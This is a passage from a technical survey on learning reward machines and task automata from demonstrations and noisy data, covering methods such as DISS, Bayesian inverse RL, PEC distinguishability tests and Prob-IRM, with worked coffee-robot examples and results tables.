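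They tested DISS on an 8-by-8 grid, with runs of up to 15 steps and wind that pushes the robot down one time in 32. In one experiment, DISS got two complete recordings and could choose any automaton over the four colours. In the other, it got only the unfinished recording described above, and every candidate had to include recharging and avoiding lava. They compared DISS with enumerating automata by size and with a version of DISS that picks the point of departure at random.

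DISS found more probable automata in fewer rounds than either alternative. With the known requirements built in, it needed fewer than six rounds to find a probable automaton. Without them, the energy dropped sharply at about round 15, when the algorithm discovered that touching lava ruins a run for good. Since most of the computing time goes into planning for each new automaton, the total times are worth comparing too:

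| Experiment | DISS | Random departures | Enumeration by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two complete recordings, any automaton | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| One unfinished recording, known requirements | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

Both times the best automaton required a visit to the drying tile between water and charger. It differed from the true automaton on some sequences, but the layout and the 15-step limit made those differences undetectable. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues add that avoiding lava can't be learned from a grid without lava. The evidence comes from a single task on a single grid. Removing blank tiles from the invented runs also helped, as did collapsing repeated colours into one, which favours automata that don't count.

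### Bayesian inference over reward machines

An automaton that only accepts or rejects cannot represent a task in which strong coffee is worth 2 and weak coffee 1. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, infer full reward machines from behaviour alone. For each candidate machine, they solve the product process, run the recorded labels through the machine to find the node at each step, and give each recorded action a probability proportional to exp(αQ), where Q is the action's value under an optimal policy and α sets how careful the demonstrator is. They use α = 50, which makes an action whose value is 0.1 lower about 150 times less likely.

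The prior favours machines with few node changes and few rewards. Each transition has a prior probability of 3/5 of staying at the same node and 3/4 of giving no reward. In a machine with three nodes where the only rewards are 0 and 1, moving to a particular other node is a third as probable as staying, and a reward of 1 is a third as probable as a reward of 0. The designer supplies the number of nodes and the list of possible rewards. The learner starts from a random machine, changes a few entries at a time, and keeps or rejects each change much as DISS does.

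When α is high, even similar machines have enormously different likelihoods, so the prior becomes irrelevant and the search gets stuck. To counter this, Topper and colleagues raise the likelihood to the power 1/T, with a final T between 50 and 300, and leave the prior unchanged. In the coffee task they recorded up to 10,000 actions and used T = 300, so the data influence the result about as much as 33 actions would without the adjustment. They report the machine that scores highest under this adjusted rule, which may not be the most probable machine under the original model.

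| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Steps each | Demonstrator's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 1,000 | 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Strong and weak coffee | 4 | 300 | 100 | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner can beat the demonstrator because the demonstrator's actions are noisy, while the learner acts optimally on its inferred machine. The rewards are weaker evidence that the machine is correct. The machine inferred for the coffee task is exactly right. In the task with two strengths of coffee, the machine has one wrong transition. Stepping on a decoration with strong coffee leads to the node for weak coffee instead of ending the task. In the recharging task, the machine lacks the rule against recharging while wet, which the 2017 search found among its 930 candidates. The noisy demonstrator rarely got wet, so the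 rule had little effect on the data. The learner still earned full reward because its best route avoids the water.

Topper and colleagues claim a favourable comparison with an existing method in their abstract, but they did not run the 2017 algorithm on their tasks. They estimated that working out the implications among their millions of candidates would take weeks or months. They also acknowledge that their method cannot find the number of nodes or query the demonstrator about doubtful situations. The learner in Shehab and colleagues' 2026 work requests extensions of recorded trajectories, but it starts from knowledge of the demonstrator's policy rather than a handful of runs.

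### Robots that stack blocks

Planning for every candidate is feasible on a small grid but not for a robot arm that works from camera images. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) infer the automaton without a likelihood or a search. They assume that the demonstrator's sub-goals are the situations that recur most often in the recordings, find them by clustering, and reduce each demonstration to the order in which it reached them. The automaton has one node for each set of sub-goals that some demonstration had completed at some point. Each transition's probability is the share of demonstrations reaching its start node that then took it.

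In one test, a person built two stacks of two blocks nine times in front of a robot arm's camera. The automaton allowed exactly the six orders of the four placements that put each lower block before the one on top of it. Four well-chosen demonstrations are enough to yield all six, because the nodes are sets and an order can start along one recorded path and finish along another. The robot follows the most probable transition at each node. When the yellow block was missing, it replanned twice and carried on with the other blocks.

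The construction is fast, and its running time grows linearly with the number of demonstrations. A satisfiability-based learner given the same sequences of sub-goals ran out of time on tasks with more than three sub-goals. The construction is fast because it allows only one form of memory. The automaton records which sub-goals the robot has completed, but not their order, and it counts each only once. In the coffee task, with coffee (c) and the office (o) as sub-goals, the histories c, o and o, c lead to the same node, although the next visit to the office earns 0 after c, o and 1 after o, c.

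*Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) applies the idea to video from simulation. A neural network trained on ordinary photographs converts each frame into a list of numbers, and each cluster of similar frames becomes both a label and a node in the machine. The robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the final node, 0 for moving to a node closer to it, a small penalty for staying at the same node, and a larger one for moving away. On five tasks with two or three blocks, the method found the correct machine from one to six demonstrations. A program generated these demonstrations to cover every possible order, which is why placing three blocks took six. The researchers also tuned the clustering and the threshold for recognising a sub-goal separately for each task.

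They then trained the simulated arm with the inferred machine and with a handmade one that used the true positions of the blocks. Over ten training runs per task, the arm learned at similar speeds with both machines on most tasks. It earned higher rewards with the handmade machine when stacking three blocks. It placed three separate blocks more accurately with the inferred machine, but only because two of the training runs with the handmade machine failed. In all five tasks the current image shows which blocks are already in place, so the reward does not depend on the past. The machine's nodes make a long task easier to learn by dividing it into stages, but the experiments do not test whether the method can find a memory that the task needs.

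## Which machines can no amount of the same data tell apart?

In the stacking task, a million demonstrations were enough to single out the true machine. But no amount of data from a policy can separate two machines that assign exactly the same probability to every recording that policy can produce. Whether they do depends on the two machines, the environment and the policy, so a designer can sometimes work it out before collecting any data.

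### Three senses in which machines are the same

In the strictest sense, two machines are the same if they give the same rewards on every sequence of labels. By the Myhill–Nerode argument, the smallest of these machines is unique apart from the names of its nodes, so it doesn't matter if a learner confuses two versions of it.

A looser sense of equivalence compares machines only on attainable sequences, those that some run of the environment can produce. In the three-cell office, the five-node machine that L* returns and the two-node coffee machine differ on an o directly after a c, which never happens. In a typical run on Xu and colleagues' right-of-way task, the last machine their algorithm inferred differed from the one they had written, but both gave the same rewards on every attainable sequence.

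Policy equivalence is the loosest of the three. Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent in a given environment if their optimal policies, with the entropy bonus, act identically after every attainable history.

Machines that agree on all sequences also agree on the attainable ones, and agreement on attainable sequences implies policy equivalence. If an attainable history ends in state s, any possible continuation extends it to another attainable history, so both machines give the same rewards from then on. The entropy bonus depends only on the action probabilities, so every way of acting from s has the same expected return under both machines. Each available action therefore has the same value Q under both, and the formula for the optimal policy gives it the same probability.

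Neither implication holds in reverse. The five-node machine is a counterexample for the first. For the second, a counterexample is the machine that rewards the first cup instead of the delivery, which is policy-equivalent to the coffee machine.

That last equivalence holds only in the three-cell office and would fail if the corridor had two cells instead of one. By the theorem of Cao and colleagues, two rewards lead to the same policy only if they differ by v(s, u) − γ E[v(s′, u′)] for some function v. The robot can step back and forth between the two corridor cells, and both machines give 0 reward for this, so v must be 0 in both cells at either node. It must then be 0 in the office as well. Since v cannot make up for the missing delivery reward, the two machines would lead to different policies.

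The entropy bonus makes policy equivalence stricter than it is for an ordinary optimal demonstrator. Without the bonus, doubling every reward leaves the best actions unchanged. With λ = 0.2, doubling the rewards in the three-cell office raises the odds that a robot without coffee goes left from about 9 to 1 to almost 90 to 1, so a learner can also infer the size of the rewards from the behaviour.

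### A demonstrator that makes no mistakes

Policy equivalence describes what a learner could infer from complete knowledge of a policy. A learner that sees rewards only along the runs one policy produces may be able to infer less.

Suppose the records come from a robot that always fetches coffee before it goes to the office. Its labels run c, n, o, n, c, n, o, and its rewards 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. The coffee machine reproduces these rewards, but so does a one-node machine that gives a reward of 1 for every o. A learner that looks for a minimal machine will return the one-node machine, no matter how many deliveries the records contain. A robot that acts on this machine will go back and forth between the middle cell and the office and get no reward.

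Seeing a visit to the office without coffee would correct the mistake. A demonstrator with the entropy bonus makes such visits, but less often as it gets better. When it stands in the middle cell without coffee, it goes to the office about one time in ten at λ = 0.2, one time in 90 at λ = 0.1, and one time in 7,700 at λ = 0.05.

JIRP, an algorithm that learns a machine and a policy together, avoids this problem because it keeps taking random actions, which a learner with a fixed set of records cannot do.

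### Odds that never move

Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, ask when data from a fixed behaviour policy can separate two candidate models. In their example, a freight planner avoids a route for one period after every late delivery on it, believing that lateness carries over into the next period. The records can't show whether this is true, because they never include a shipment sent on the route in the period after a late one.

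Their models are regular decision processes, in which both the next observation and the reward depend on the past through the current node of a finite automaton. The reward counts as part of the observation, so a reward machine together with its environment is a special case.

A history h is now a sequence of actions and observations. The likelihood L_M(h) is the product, over all steps, of the probability that model M gives to the observation, given the action and everything before it. The likelihood leaves out the probabilities with which the policy chose the actions. Two models M and M′ are equivalent under a behaviour policy π if

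L_M(h) = L_M′(h) for every history h whose actions π has a positive probability of taking.

This is weaker than requiring equal likelihoods for all histories, because it ignores everything that π never tries.

Now suppose a designer gives the two models prior probabilities w and w′ and then observes h. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds are

w Π(h) L_M(h) / (w′ Π(h) L_M′(h)),

where Π(h) is the probability that the policy would choose the actions in h. The factor Π(h) is the same for both models and cancels. If the models are equivalent under π, the likelihoods cancel as well, as long as they are not zero, and w/w′ is left. The odds after any amount of data are the odds from before.

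In the coffee example, suppose the prior divides a machine's probability by 10 for every node. The one-node machine starts out ten times as likely as the coffee machine, and after a million deliveries it is still ten times as likely. That ratio comes only from the designer's preference for small machines, not from the data. Murjani and Patel point out that you can't tell from a single run whether the odds are fixed or changing slowly.

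The argument takes one line. They acknowledge that the effect is known from causal inference and from evaluating policies on data from other policies, and they contribute a way to detect it.

### A maze in which the agent visits every node

One might expect that a policy which visits every node of the true automaton will reveal it. Murjani and Patel refute this with a small version of the T-maze, a standard memory test in which a cue at the start tells the agent which way to turn at the end of a corridor. Their agent has two actions, "wait" and "run", and each step shows it either "left" or "right". Two models are in question:

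- In the cue model, the first observation is a cue that the automaton remembers from then on. Waiting shows left or right at random, and running shows the cue.
- In the blind model, both actions always show left or right at random, so one node is enough.

The behaviour policy always waits. If the cue model is true, the agent is at the "left" node or the "right" node after the first step, each with probability 1/2, so the data cover all three nodes. But both models give every sequence of n observations probability (1/2)ⁿ, so the odds between them never change. Running after a cue would separate them, since the history "wait, left; run, right" has probability 0 in the cue model and 1/4 in the blind one. If the cue model is true, each run after a cue doubles the odds in its favour, because the cue model predicts the outcome with certainty and the blind model gives it probability 1/2.

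An ordinary Markov decision process can be identified from data in which the agent takes every action in every state. Here, taking every action at every node of the true model is not enough. Suppose the blind model is true, and the agent runs at the first step and waits at every step after that. The agent has taken both actions at the true model's only node, but both models predict the same observations, because there is no cue yet at the first step and running then gives a random result in either model.

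### Testing a pair of machines

Murjani and Patel's test runs both automata together on the same history and tracks the pair of nodes they reach. A pair disagrees on an action if the two models predict different probabilities for what follows that action. They prove that two models are equivalent under π exactly when π has probability zero of ever reaching a pair and taking an action on which the pair disagrees.

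1. Suppose π can reach such a pair and take such an action, and consider the earliest point in a run where this happens. The predictions agreed at every step before, so both models give the history so far the same positive likelihood. For some next observation their predictions differ, and the history that ends with this observation has different likelihoods. The models are not equivalent under π.
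2. Conversely, suppose the models are not equivalent under π. Take a shortest history that shows this. One step earlier the two likelihoods were equal, and they were not zero, because otherwise both would have stayed zero. The difference must come from the last prediction, so π reached a disagreeing pair and took the action that matters.

The test uses predictions at pairs of nodes because the likelihoods are hard to compare directly. Each likelihood is a product, and two products can be equal even when their factors differ, as 1/2 · 2/3 and 1/3 · 1 are. In general, no finite automaton can recognise the histories on which the likelihoods differ.

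For two reward machines in the same environment, the models can disagree only about rewards, and the search runs over triples of an environment state and one node from each machine. Here is the search for the coffee machine and the one-node machine, with the robot that always fetches coffee first:

| Cell | Node of the coffee machine | Robot's move | Reward under the coffee machine | Reward under the one-node machine |
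|---|---|---|---|---|
| middle | u₀ | left, to the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| coffee | u₁ | back to the middle | 0 | 0 |
| middle | u₁ | right, to the office | 1 | 1 |
| office | u₀ | back to the middle | 0 | 0 |

The last move returns the robot to where it began, and the machines have agreed at every step. They are therefore equivalent under this policy for runs of any length.

From the first row, the robot never goes right without coffee, a move that earns 0 under one machine and 1 under the other. The designer can find such a move automatically by repeating the search with all actions allowed. The search proceeds in order of distance from the start, so the first disagreement it finds gives a shortest experiment that would separate the machines. In the office this experiment takes one step, and in the T-maze it is to run after seeing a cue.

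The published algorithm, PEC, assumes that the set of actions the policy might take is the same after every history. The coffee robot violates this assumption because in the middle cell it goes right only when it has coffee. PEC would assume that the robot can always go right, and would wrongly report that its data separate the two machines. Murjani and Patel describe how to fix this by tracking the policy's own memory along with the two nodes. The table needs no extra column for this, because the coffee machine's node already determines the robot's choice. The fix fails only if no finite automaton can determine which actions the policy might take.

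PEC's running time is proportional to the number of node pairs times the number of actions times the number of observations. In reported tests on 3,700 pairs of models, it gave the same answers as comparing all histories up to a fixed length. It took 4.65 seconds to certify that two models with about a million node pairs were equivalent.

### The missing experiment

An experiment may need several actions in the right order. In the cheat bandit, a test environment with three slot-machine arms, playing the second arm and then the third unlocks the highest payoff. The behaviour policy never plays the third arm. An agent that reacted by playing only the third arm would learn just as little, because it would never play the second arm first.

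Murjani and Patel also tried choosing experiments by expected information gain, the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty about which model is right. Choosing one action at a time is unreliable, because in all four test environments the first action alone has an expected gain of exactly zero. It found a separating experiment in two of the four environments. In one of the others, the rotating maze, success depended on the order in which the program listed the actions. Searching all action sequences of the right length worked every time, but the computation required grows exponentially with the length. PEC supplies the length but does not reduce the computation.

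In the same four environments, where the experiments are short, designed deviations gave no better data than uniformly random actions. Design helps when the agent must make many correct moves to reach the experiment. In a corridor where the agent has to make seven correct moves and then test the last room, a random agent succeeds about once in 2⁸ = 256 attempts. After five runs there, the designed experiment had multiplied the odds for the true model by about 1,000, and random actions by about 1.15 (geometric means over ten repetitions).

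### The assumption behind guarantees for recorded data

In 2023 Roberto Cipollone and colleagues published RegORL, the first provably efficient algorithm for learning regular decision processes offline, meaning from a fixed set of records. Its guarantee assumes that the behaviour policy makes different nodes distinguishable. *Offline RL in Regular Decision Processes* (Deb, Cipollone and colleagues, 2025) defines the distinguishability μ₀ by comparing every pair of different nodes that the automaton can be at after the same number of steps. Each node has a probability distribution over everything the policy might go on to do and see from there, and μ₀ is the smallest distance between the two distributions in any pair. RegORL measures this distance as the largest difference in probability for any single continuation.

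*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021), an earlier paper on agents that explore for themselves, defines distinguishability for a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. Such a policy can take any action at any point, so nodes that differ in any way the agent can still observe also differ in their continuations. This is not guaranteed under a fixed behaviour policy, where μ₀ can be zero.

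Murjani and Patel computed μ₀ exactly for their four environments, under the original behaviour policy and under one that sometimes takes the missing action:

| Environment | What the automaton has to remember | Behaviour policy | μ₀ | μ₀ with the missing action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-maze | the first cue | always waits | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rotating bandit | the current odds of the arms, which change after every reward | always plays the same arm | 0 | 1/4 |
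| Cheat bandit | progress through the secret sequence | never plays the third arm | 0 | 1/24 |
| Rotating maze | the orientation, which changes every three moves | never moves | no nodes to compare | 9/256 |

The assumption fails in three of the four environments. It holds trivially in the rotating maze, because an agent that never moves reaches only one node at each step. This doesn't make the data more useful, and the two candidate models are equivalent under PEC there too. The two criteria differ because μ₀ compares nodes within the true model, while PEC compares two models.

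The table shows that the assumption can fail for simple policies in benchmark tasks, and that adding the missing action makes it hold again. Two of the three failures are bandits from earlier research. The count of three in four is weak evidence of how often real records have this defect, because every environment is a small simulation with known answers and a behaviour policy chosen to avoid an informative action.

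When μ₀ is positive but tiny, the learner needs a great deal of data. Deb and colleagues show this in a longer T-maze with random observations along the corridor. Any single continuation becomes exponentially unlikely as the corridor grows, so μ₀ shrinks exponentially. To avoid this, they compare the probabilities of sets of continuations, such as all those in which the agent goes north at some point and receives a reward. This set has probability 0.5 from one kind of node and 0 from the other, however long the corridor is. Using sets does not help with the three failures above, because two identical distributions give every set the same probability. Deb and colleagues still have to assume that their version of μ₀ is positive.

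They also found an error in the proof of the 2023 guarantee, whose four authors all worked on the new paper. The required data grow with 1/μ₀² rather than 1/μ₀. Murjani and Patel use the uncorrected formula to conclude that RegORL needs four times as much data for each additional room in their corridor. Since μ₀ falls by a factor of 4 per room, the corrected formula gives sixteen times as much.

PEC has limits of its own:

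- It answers a question about two models that the designer has already written down. A certificate for the coffee machine and the one-node machine does not cover the other candidates, and whether a data set singles out one machine from a whole class remains an open problem.
- The test compares exact probabilities, but two estimates of the same probability almost never agree exactly. Murjani and Patel therefore allow a tolerance, which works only if the estimation error is less than a quarter of the smallest real difference between the models.
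- If the designer doesn't know the behaviour policy, PEC has to read the possible actions off the records, and it treats an action too rare to appear there as one the policy never takes.
- Observations must come from a finite set.

### The memory a reward needs and the memory behaviour displays

The robot that always fetches coffee first leaves evidence of its memory, because its choices in the middle cell supply negative examples. Under the one-node machine, the best policy is always to go right, so a designer who assumes that the robot acts well can reject that machine. But a robot that alternates between the two ends out of habit, regardless of reward, would leave the same record. The designer can infer from behaviour what the robot keeps track of, but needs an assumption about its competence to infer that the reward depends on it.

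A good policy can need more nodes than the rewards do, as in the cookie domain, or fewer, as in a variant of the stacking task that Shehab and colleagues call stack-avoid. In stack-avoid, the robot must produce one arrangement of blocks and then another without passing through a forbidden arrangement. The true machine has four nodes: one for the start, one for having made the first arrangement, one for success and one for failure. After success, the robot earns 1 at every step forever. If it makes the forbidden arrangement, it earns 0.2 at once and then 0 forever.

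The solver found a machine with three nodes that fits the robot's policy. The robot reaches the machine's single end node either by completing the task or by making the forbidden arrangement. One node is enough for both outcomes because nothing the robot does after either one affects its reward. With the entropy bonus, it therefore chooses uniformly at random among all actions in both cases, so its behaviour doesn't distinguish them.

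The smaller machine is an exact substitute for the true one, not only up to the depth used. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step from completion onwards is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 at the moment of completion. Suppose the three-node machine gives a reward of 100 for completing the task, 0.2 for the forbidden arrangement, and 0 ever after. Before either event, the values are the same under both machines, so the robot acts the same way. After either event, it acts at random under both. The two machines are therefore policy-equivalent.

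With four nodes allowed and histories of up to eight labels, the solver found more than 1,000 solutions. Shehab and colleagues take this to mean that singling out a machine of the true size requires a policy of greater depth. But greater depth can only add pairs of histories after which the robot acts differently, and there are no such pairs for success and failure at any depth. Every four-node machine that is a redundant version of the three-node one survives all the additional constraints. Here is how many there are, if we count only non-stuttering machines and count different names for the nodes separately, as the solver does:

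| How the fourth node is redundant | Machines |
|---|---|
| The machine never reaches it | 432 |
| It is a second end node | 552 |
| It duplicates the start node or the middle node | 42 |
| Total | 1,026 |

For the first row, the four transitions of a node that the machine never reaches can be filled in 3 · 3 · 4 · 2 = 72 ways without violating the non-stuttering rule, and the nodes other than the initial one can be named in six ways. The true machine is in the second row, once for each of the six namings. So at least 1,026 solutions would remain at any depth, and these may be all of the "more than 1,000" that the solver found.

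Observed rewards would settle the question, because a robot that has succeeded receives 1 at the next step and one that has failed receives 0. A machine that reproduces the reward traces must therefore have separate nodes for success and failure, so it needs all four nodes.

The same task also contains an ambiguity that more data could remove. From 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the learner narrowed the three-node machines to two, each under two names, and a million demonstrations did not narrow them further. The wrong machine stays at the middle node when the robot makes the forbidden arrangement. The learner can rule it out only by seeing the robot return to the first arrangement after the forbidden one and comparing its actions there with those of a robot that never made the mistake. The environment allows such runs, but a robot that moves blocks at random seldom produces them.

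## How does a learner end up with the wrong memory?

A learned machine can be wrong in three ways. It can have too few nodes, so that histories with different consequences lead to the same node. In the coffee task, the one-node machine that rewards every office visit makes this error. It can have too many nodes, so that it separates histories with the same consequences, as a machine with a node for every recorded history does. It can also have the right number of nodes but move between them on the wrong event. This third error is harder to notice because the machine fits the records and is as small as the true one.

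### The doorway in front of the coffee machine

Suppose the coffee machine stands in a kitchen. The robot's cells now form a row: coffee machine, doorway (labeled d), middle and office. The robot's records contain office visits without coffee, second cups and many deliveries, but every time the robot entered the doorway from the middle, it went on to the coffee machine. If we drop the label n as before, a typical trace is o, d, c, d, o with rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

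The following machine ignores coffee and still reproduces every reward in these records:

| Node | reads c | reads d | reads o |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (initial) | stay, reward 0 | go to u₁, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 |
| u₁ | stay, reward 0 | stay, reward 0 | go to u₀, reward 1 |

This door machine and the coffee machine both have two nodes, so a learner that looks for a minimal machine can't distinguish them. A prior that favours few node changes, like that of Topper and colleagues, doesn't help either, because each machine has two transitions that change the node.

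With two nodes and three labels there are 64 transition tables. The office visits settle both transitions for o, which must lead to u₀. The sequence d, c, d must lead to u₁ from either node, because the next office visit pays 1. Of the sixteen ways to fill in the transitions for d and c, six meet this condition:

| What d does | What c does | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| changes nothing | always leads to u₁ | 1 (the coffee machine) |
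| always leads to u₁ | anything | 4 |
| always switches nodes | always leads to u₀ | 1 |

One short run is enough to rule out five of the six candidates. If the robot steps into the doorway, turns back and goes to the office, it earns 0. The coffee machine predicts 0, and the other five predict 1. More records of the usual kind leave all six in place, because the coffee machine and the door machine differ only on runs in which the robot visits the doorway and then the office without fetching coffee in between.

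The consequences depend on whether the robot still receives rewards. In the door machine, the quickest way to the next reward is to walk from the office to the doorway and back, which takes four steps, while a real delivery takes six. A robot that plans with this machine will turn back at the doorway and earn nothing. An agent like that of Xu and colleagues would notice the mistake on its first such trip because it compares its rewards with its predictions, but a robot that learned from records and now works without a reward signal would never notice it.

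### Events that always occur together

A learner may drop a node if one event can't happen without another. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* describes a building where the robot can reach the office only after it has been at the coffee machine. A learner that looks for a minimal reward machine will leave out the coffee step, because reaching the office is enough to predict success.

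In that building the smaller machine predicts every reward correctly, but it fails if someone opens a second way into the office. It is also less useful for training because it has no node for having picked up the coffee, so a method that gives the agent a bonus for moving to a node closer to success can't reward that step.

The learner can avoid the omission by also learning from sequences that the environment cannot produce. Hasanbeig and colleagues (2024) generate impossible sequences, up to some length, that the current machine accepts, and repeat the learning until none remain. The right length depends on the task and is hard to choose. Sensor errors sometimes help too. If the sensor wrongly reports that the robot is in the office before it has fetched coffee, and the task does not end, the learner has a trace in which the office alone was not enough.

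### Rewards that vary

Random variation in the rewards leads an exact learner to add nodes. Suppose the robot makes three deliveries in one run and receives rewards of 0.95, 1.02 and 0.98. A machine gives one fixed reward for o at each node, so it must be at a different node before each delivery. The smallest machine that fits this run therefore counts deliveries, which has nothing to do with the task. If the next run starts with a delivery that earns a reward of 1.01, the records contain two different rewards for the same sequence of labels, and no machine of any size fits them.

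The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, which dates from 2022, gives the learner a tolerance ε, the largest distance between a reward and its mean. The designer has to know ε, for example from the stated accuracy of a sensor. The learner uses the satisfiability search of Xu and colleagues with a different rule for rewards. In place of the variables for exact rewards, each node p and label ℓ has a real number m(p, ℓ), the mean reward. If the machine is at p when it reads ℓ and the recorded reward is r, the formula requires

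|m(p, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.1, a mean of 1 accounts for all four deliveries above, and two nodes are enough again.

When a reward falls outside the tolerance, the algorithm first tries to shift the means without changing the transitions, and searches for a new machine only if that fails. Afterwards it sets each mean to the midpoint between the smallest and largest rewards recorded for that transition. If the noise is symmetric around its mean, the midpoint approaches the true mean as the data grow. The midpoint also stays within ε of every recorded reward, which an average might not.

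The tolerance can hide real differences. Suppose hot coffee gives a reward between 0.9 and 1.1, with a mean of 1, and lukewarm coffee always gives exactly 0.95. All these rewards lie within 0.1 of 1, so the learner doesn't add a node for the temperature, even though hot coffee has the higher mean reward. The convergence proof excludes such cases by assuming that two reward distributions have the same mean if they fit into one interval of width 2ε. Under this assumption, an agent that never stops taking random actions ends up with a machine with the right expected rewards, and therefore with an optimal policy.

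The researchers tested the algorithm on two tasks with ten runs each. In one, the agent has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to a market while avoiding traps. In the other, it has to plant, water, harvest and sell a crop. They compared it with two other methods:

- The exact learner of Xu and colleagues ran out of time on both tasks because it kept trying to infer larger machines.
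- The second method replayed each contradicting run several times, averaged the rewards, and then used the exact search. It learned more slowly on the mining task, with 20 replays per run. On the farming task it got stuck, although it needed only five, because the same run seldom occurs twice.

On versions of the tasks without noise, all three did equally well, so noise accounts for the differences.

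### Sensor errors

Labels can be wrong too. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* calculates how much a coffee sensor's report is worth in an office of 108 cells, two of which have coffee. The sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. If it reports coffee, the probability that there is any is

(0.99 · 2/108) / (0.99 · 2/108 + 0.01 · 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

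The sensor rarely errs, but coffee is rare as well, so about a third of its reports are false.

A single sensor error can add a node to the learned machine. Suppose the robot goes to the office, fetches coffee and returns, but the sensor misses the coffee, so the record is (o, o; 0, 1). Another run, with correct labels, is (c, o, o, o; 0, 1, 0, 0). In a two-node machine that fits the first record, an unrewarded office visit always leads to the node where the next visit is rewarded. The second record contradicts this because it contains two unrewarded visits in a row. The smallest machine that fits both records has three nodes, and the third node tracks whether the robot has made a delivery yet. If the records also contain a correct run (o, o; 0, 0), no machine fits.

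Roko Parac and colleagues proposed a method for such data, Prob-IRM, in 2024. The first version worked with tables of values for discrete states, and the 2026 paper extends it to continuous ones. It assumes that the agent always knows whether an episode ended in success, ended in failure or is unfinished, and that only the labels are unreliable. It works as follows:

1. The agent turns each sensor reading into a probability that the event occurred, as in the calculation above.
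2. From each run, the learner draws ten possible label traces, in which every event occurs with its probability. It then deletes empty labels and immediate repetitions.
3. Each distinct trace gets a penalty, which is larger if the learner drew the trace more often. The learner looks for the machine with the lowest sum of its own length and the penalties of the traces it misclassifies. Like the MAX-SAT method of Shehab and colleagues, it may leave some data unexplained.
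4. While acting, the agent keeps a probability for each node, and its policy depends on these probabilities and the state. After one report of coffee in the example above, the node for "has coffee" has a probability of 65%.
5. The agent learns a new machine when its node probabilities have, on average, predicted the ends of recent episodes badly. It adopts the new machine only if it has a better score than the old one.

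The researchers compared Prob-IRM with ISA, the exact learner of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, and with agents whose memory was either a correct handmade machine or a recurrent neural network. In the main tests, they added noise only to the sensor for the first required event, so that its reports were right 90% or 80% of the time. On the coffee task and the coffee-and-mail task in the office, Prob-IRM earned about as much as the agent with the handmade machine at every noise level, though it took longer to learn. ISA did well with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. When the robot had to visit four places in order, ISA failed to converge under noise. Prob-IRM succeeded at 90% accuracy and did worse at 80%, because of one difficult set of maps. The recurrent network solved none of the office tasks.

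ISA also failed with perfect sensors on one task, in which the agent touches balls of four colours in order. We can learn little about noise from this failure. The researchers blame their parallel training, which gave ISA all the contradicting traces at once and made it run out of time.

Prob-IRM also performs poorly on longer tasks. At 80%, it learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. The chance of recording a successful run without any sensor error falls exponentially with the length of the task, so clean examples become too rare to learn from. Learning the machine also takes more computing time. It took less than 0.01% of the total time in the coffee task, but an average of 27% and up to 75% for four places at 80%.

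When all three sensors that matter for the coffee task made errors, the learned machine did better than the correct one. False reports of coffee and of the office gradually shift probability to the node for success, and the episode ends when the two end nodes together hold 50% of the probability. With the correct machine, the episode could end before the robot had delivered anything. The learned machine shifted probability to success more slowly, so fewer episodes ended early.

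An agent with the correct machine can also misjudge which node it is in because it counts the same evidence more than once. If the robot stays at a cell where the sensor reports coffee, its estimated probability of having coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96% in two steps, although it has learned nothing new. The researchers saw little effect of this in their experiments.

### Rare events and the agent's own policy

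Prob-IRM ignores rare traces because they may be sensor errors, but a rare trace may also be the only evidence for a part of the machine. The researchers show this using a task with perfect sensors that ends in success at either of two places, A or B. Ignoring every trace would add a total penalty of 10, and each transition in the machine adds a penalty of 6. The traces for the less frequent place account for at most half of the total trace penalty, so ignoring them adds at most 5. This is less than the 6 for a second transition, so the learner always returns a machine that recognises only one of the places.

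If the agent keeps visiting the places in a way that contradicts the current machine, the learner switches back and forth between the two wrong machines forever. The first few switches take only two or three new traces each, but the number eventually grows because the new traces must outweigh all the old ones. A switch takes seven new traces by the tenth machine and about 500 million by the hundredth, so in practice the learner would stop at one of the two.

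A larger penalty total makes the learner explain more of the data. In the coffee-and-mail task, totals of 100 and 200 led to machines too simple to solve the task reliably. Higher totals gave better results, but they varied more between runs. The researchers settled on a total of 3,200.

The agent's own policy can also make necessary evidence rare. Once the robot acts on the coffee machine, it almost always fetches coffee before it goes to the office. Visits without coffee then make up less and less of the data, and their penalties shrink too. Eventually the penalty for ignoring these visits may be smaller than the penalty for keeping the node that explains them, so the learner drops the node that made the policy good. The exact learners in earlier sections don't have this problem because they keep every contradicting trace and must satisfy all of them, however old or rare.

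Prob-IRM counters this by generating extra traces from the current machine. It lists every path from the initial node to success or failure, takes all subsequences of each path, and classifies each one by the node where it leaves the machine. For a machine that requires A, B, C and D in order, these include "A, B", which is classified as unfinished. The learner adds these traces to the observed ones, giving each generated trace a quarter of the weight of an observed one. In the task with four colours at 80%, this made learning substantially faster.

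The generated traces preserve everything in the current machine, including its mistakes. If the robot has learned the door machine, the list will contain "d, o" as a success, the one sequence the learner needs to see fail. The technique keeps a learner from forgetting nodes, but it can delay correcting a node tied to the wrong event.

A random policy also produces biased data. In the coffee task, stepping on a decoration ends the episode in failure, and the policy does this more often than it completes a delivery. When the researchers weighted all traces equally, the first machine recorded only that the robot must avoid decorations. They therefore gave successes, failures and unfinished runs equal total weight, which made learning faster and more stable.

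### When more history makes an imitator worse

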